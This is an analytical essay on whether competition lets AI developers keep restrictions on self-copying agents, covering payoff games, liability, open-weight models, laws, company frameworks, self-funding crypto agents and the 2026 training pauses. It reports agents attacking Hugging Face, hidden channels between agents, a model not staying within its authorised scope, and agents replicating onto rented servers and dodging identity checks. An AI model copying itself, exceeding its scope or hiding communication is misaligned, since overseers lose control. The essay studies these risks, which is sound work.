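Suppose developers A and B each earn $10 million a month while both keep a restriction. A developer that drops it alone takes $4 million a month in business from the other. Each developer that drops the restriction also makes accidents more likely, which costs A and B an expected $2 million a month each. The table shows monthly earnings in millions of dollars, with A's first.

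| | B keeps the restriction | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restriction | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A drops it | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps the restriction, A earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 6 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. Each therefore earns more by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 6 although both would have earned 10 by keeping the restriction.

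In this game, a developer drops the restriction whenever the business it would gain or protect is worth more than its own expected loss from accidents. A ban on self-copying costs a large company little, because the company can still start as many instances as it likes. If dropping the ban were worth only $1 million a month, both developers would keep it without any law. A limit on how many instances the company may run costs much more, so competition is more likely to end it. However, developers may welcome a limit that keeps their prices up.

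### What would make keeping the restriction pay

Liability could change the result. Suppose each developer that drops the restriction causes an expected $3 million a month in harm to outsiders, and the law makes the developer pay for it. A developer that drops the restriction while its rival keeps it would then earn $9 million a month, less than the $10 million from keeping it. If the rival has already dropped it, doing the same would earn $3 million, less than the $4 million from keeping it.

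This works only if the developer can pay. If the $3 million represents a 1 per cent chance each month of $300 million in damage, a company with only $100 million to its name would pay an average of $1 million a month, and dropping the restriction would bring in $11 million. *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond, and letting authorities freeze their funds. It also warns that full legal personhood for agents could shield the people who deploy them.

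A shared fear of losing control has a different effect. Suppose both developers come to believe that an uncontrollable agent would cost each of them $5 million a month instead of $2 million, and that a second one would add no further harm.

| | B keeps the restriction | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restriction | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| A drops it | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. If A thinks B will keep the restriction with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 10*p* + (1 − *p*) from keeping it and 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from dropping it. Keeping it is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Even two frightened developers may therefore drop a restriction if neither trusts the other enough.

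Anthropic's public position on pausing AI development resembles this game. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company supports a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stop under the same conditions. Earlier, in February 2026, it dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The position is consistent with a real fear of losing control, but it doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until its rivals agree.

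Verification would help by giving each developer grounds to trust the other. In the original game, it would also make cheating less profitable. A developer that secretly drops the restriction earns an extra $2 million a month until its rival notices and does the same. After that, both earn $4 million a month less than before. If each developer values a dollar next month at δ dollars today, and the rival takes *d* months to notice, keeping the restriction pays when

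δ^*d* > 1/3.

If a developer values each month at 0.9 times the month before (δ = 0.9), the agreement survives even if the rival takes up to ten months to notice a violation. A developer that expects the race to end soon cares less about later months, so its δ is lower. At δ = 0.7, the rival would have to notice within three months.

An agreement about hardware is more likely to last than one about messages between agents, because it is easier to verify. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and check the quotas on them, but OpenAI failed to find all the channels between its own agents before the Hugging Face attack.

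The more developers an agreement depends on, the less likely it is to hold. If ten developers each independently have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a restriction, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights leaves the choice of restrictions to everyone who downloads them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 wants an agent that copies itself, ten people will try to build one.

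Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 and puts the gap at 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that some companies hosting open-weight models may run them badly, which would make the lag look larger than it is.

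AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks, the skill most relevant to an agent that has to break into machines. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the sudden improvement it saw in closed models in April 2026. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

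Going by Epoch's average, a restriction that applies only to closed models would give about four months of protection before open-weight models gained the same dangerous ability, or eight months if the gap is twice as long. Each new ability would bring another delay, but the delays wouldn't add up to lasting protection. Four months is enough time to fix a known flaw in a company's servers, but too little to replace millions of old household devices that no longer receive updates.

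A restriction that slowed the training of closed models might also slow open-weight ones, because some of their developers may rely on distilling closed models. The hardware that the largest models need also slows their spread, but self-copying doesn't require a model of that size. The Fudan group's *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with only 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, copied itself in 10 per cent of trials. The success rate was 70 per cent at 123 billion weights.

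### Red lines and laws

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Pan and colleagues name Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who endorsed them. The principles don't call for developers to stop building such systems, and endorsing the principles created no legal duty.

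In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists signed a stricter statement in Beijing. It says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that this includes building new systems with similar or greater abilities. It doesn't say how specific the approval must be. Someone who launches an agent and tells it to make copies whenever it can afford them might claim to have approved every copy. The statement is not binding on anyone, including the companies that some of its signatories advise.

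The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It gives self-replication as an example of what they might prohibit. The call itself has no legal force.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of those models, and to consider the ability to self-replicate when they do. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks either way, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

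California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading human control, and to report serious incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, but mostly concern content, data and users' rights.

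None of these laws specifically bans an agent from copying itself. The European and Californian laws put most of their duties on large developers, which already have little to gain from self-copying. They would do much less to stop an individual from setting up a self-copying agent with an open-weight model, though hacking and fraud laws would apply if the agent broke into computers or cheated people.

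### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers also have their own safety frameworks, which describe what a company will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Three of these frameworks once featured autonomous replication prominently but later reduced its role.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated the ability to survive and replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further testing. The replication threshold was therefore already gone when the February 2026 revision dropped the promise about training that Nolan describes. According to Nolan, the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

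OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned its highest risk level to models that could survive and replicate with little human direction. In April 2025 the company moved replication to a list of research topics that don't determine whether it can release a model. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a warning level for models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version left that level out.

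As the competition argument predicts, these changes came while models were getting better at copying themselves. But the companies may have decided that replication does little harm without other dangerous abilities, such as hacking or automated research, which their frameworks still cover. The changes alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Agents offered as self-funding and self-copying

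In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, open-source software for agents that are supposed to pay their own costs. An automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its server and its use of a model. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, an automaton that makes a profit can create a copy and put money in the copy's wallet. In the project's description, Wen promises "No human operator required" and adds that an automaton that cannot pay "stops existing".

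TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of automatons were running. He said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money and how. If his account is accurate, a human operator was paying at least part of the server costs.

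There is little other evidence of earnings. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat describes more than 230 hours on Wen's hosting service and gives a balance of about $7.61. Nobody appears to have verified the post's claims, and a balance doesn't show how much the agent earned.

Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* reports a claim by the developer Roland Bewick that his OpenClaw agent, Molty21, set up a second agent, AuTomek. Molty21 reportedly used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy AI credits, then started AuTomek, which went to work on marketing for the payments company Alby. Bewick says no one intervened, but he had supplied the wallet and the original agent.

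*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published four months later, still says, based on RepliBench, that current models can't replicate onto outside infrastructure. Palisade's experiment and Bewick's account both suggest that this is out of date. An agent that can pay in cryptocurrency may be able to avoid identity checks by choosing a provider that doesn't require them.

Automaton, like OpenClaw, relies on outside models. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised Automaton for claiming sovereignty while depending on models run by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies cut the agents off, the agents could switch to an open-weight model.

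Making a profit is harder. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a developer whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The makers of MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model, report that it costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, an agent earning $200 a week would spend $168 on running continuously and have $32 left, before paying for servers or failed attempts. The leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Most earlier self-funding agents depended on selling novelty cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

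If self-copying agents become profitable, competition could favour the less restrained ones. In a simulation by Dogariu and Pouwelse, the less cautious servers multiplied faster. They kept as little as 81 days' running costs in reserve after starting another server, compared with up to 114 days' for the most cautious. If agents pass on their settings with small changes, a developer could release only cautious agents and still end up with mostly incautious ones.

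### The pauses of 2026

Two companies held back in 2026 while their rivals continued, contrary to the strongest version of the competition argument, which is that no company will do this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks that summer and halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners.

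OpenAI went further in September after more incidents. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

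These decisions fit the game if the incidents made the companies expect larger losses from accidents. An attack on another company brings legal and political trouble even if competitors keep training. The August pause was also a fairly small sacrifice, since two weeks is only about an eighth of the four-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. A permanent limit on copying or communication would continue to put a company at a disadvantage long after people had forgotten the incident that led to it.

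The pauses also show that a company's written policy is only a rough guide to what it will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards, but a few months later it paused some of its training.
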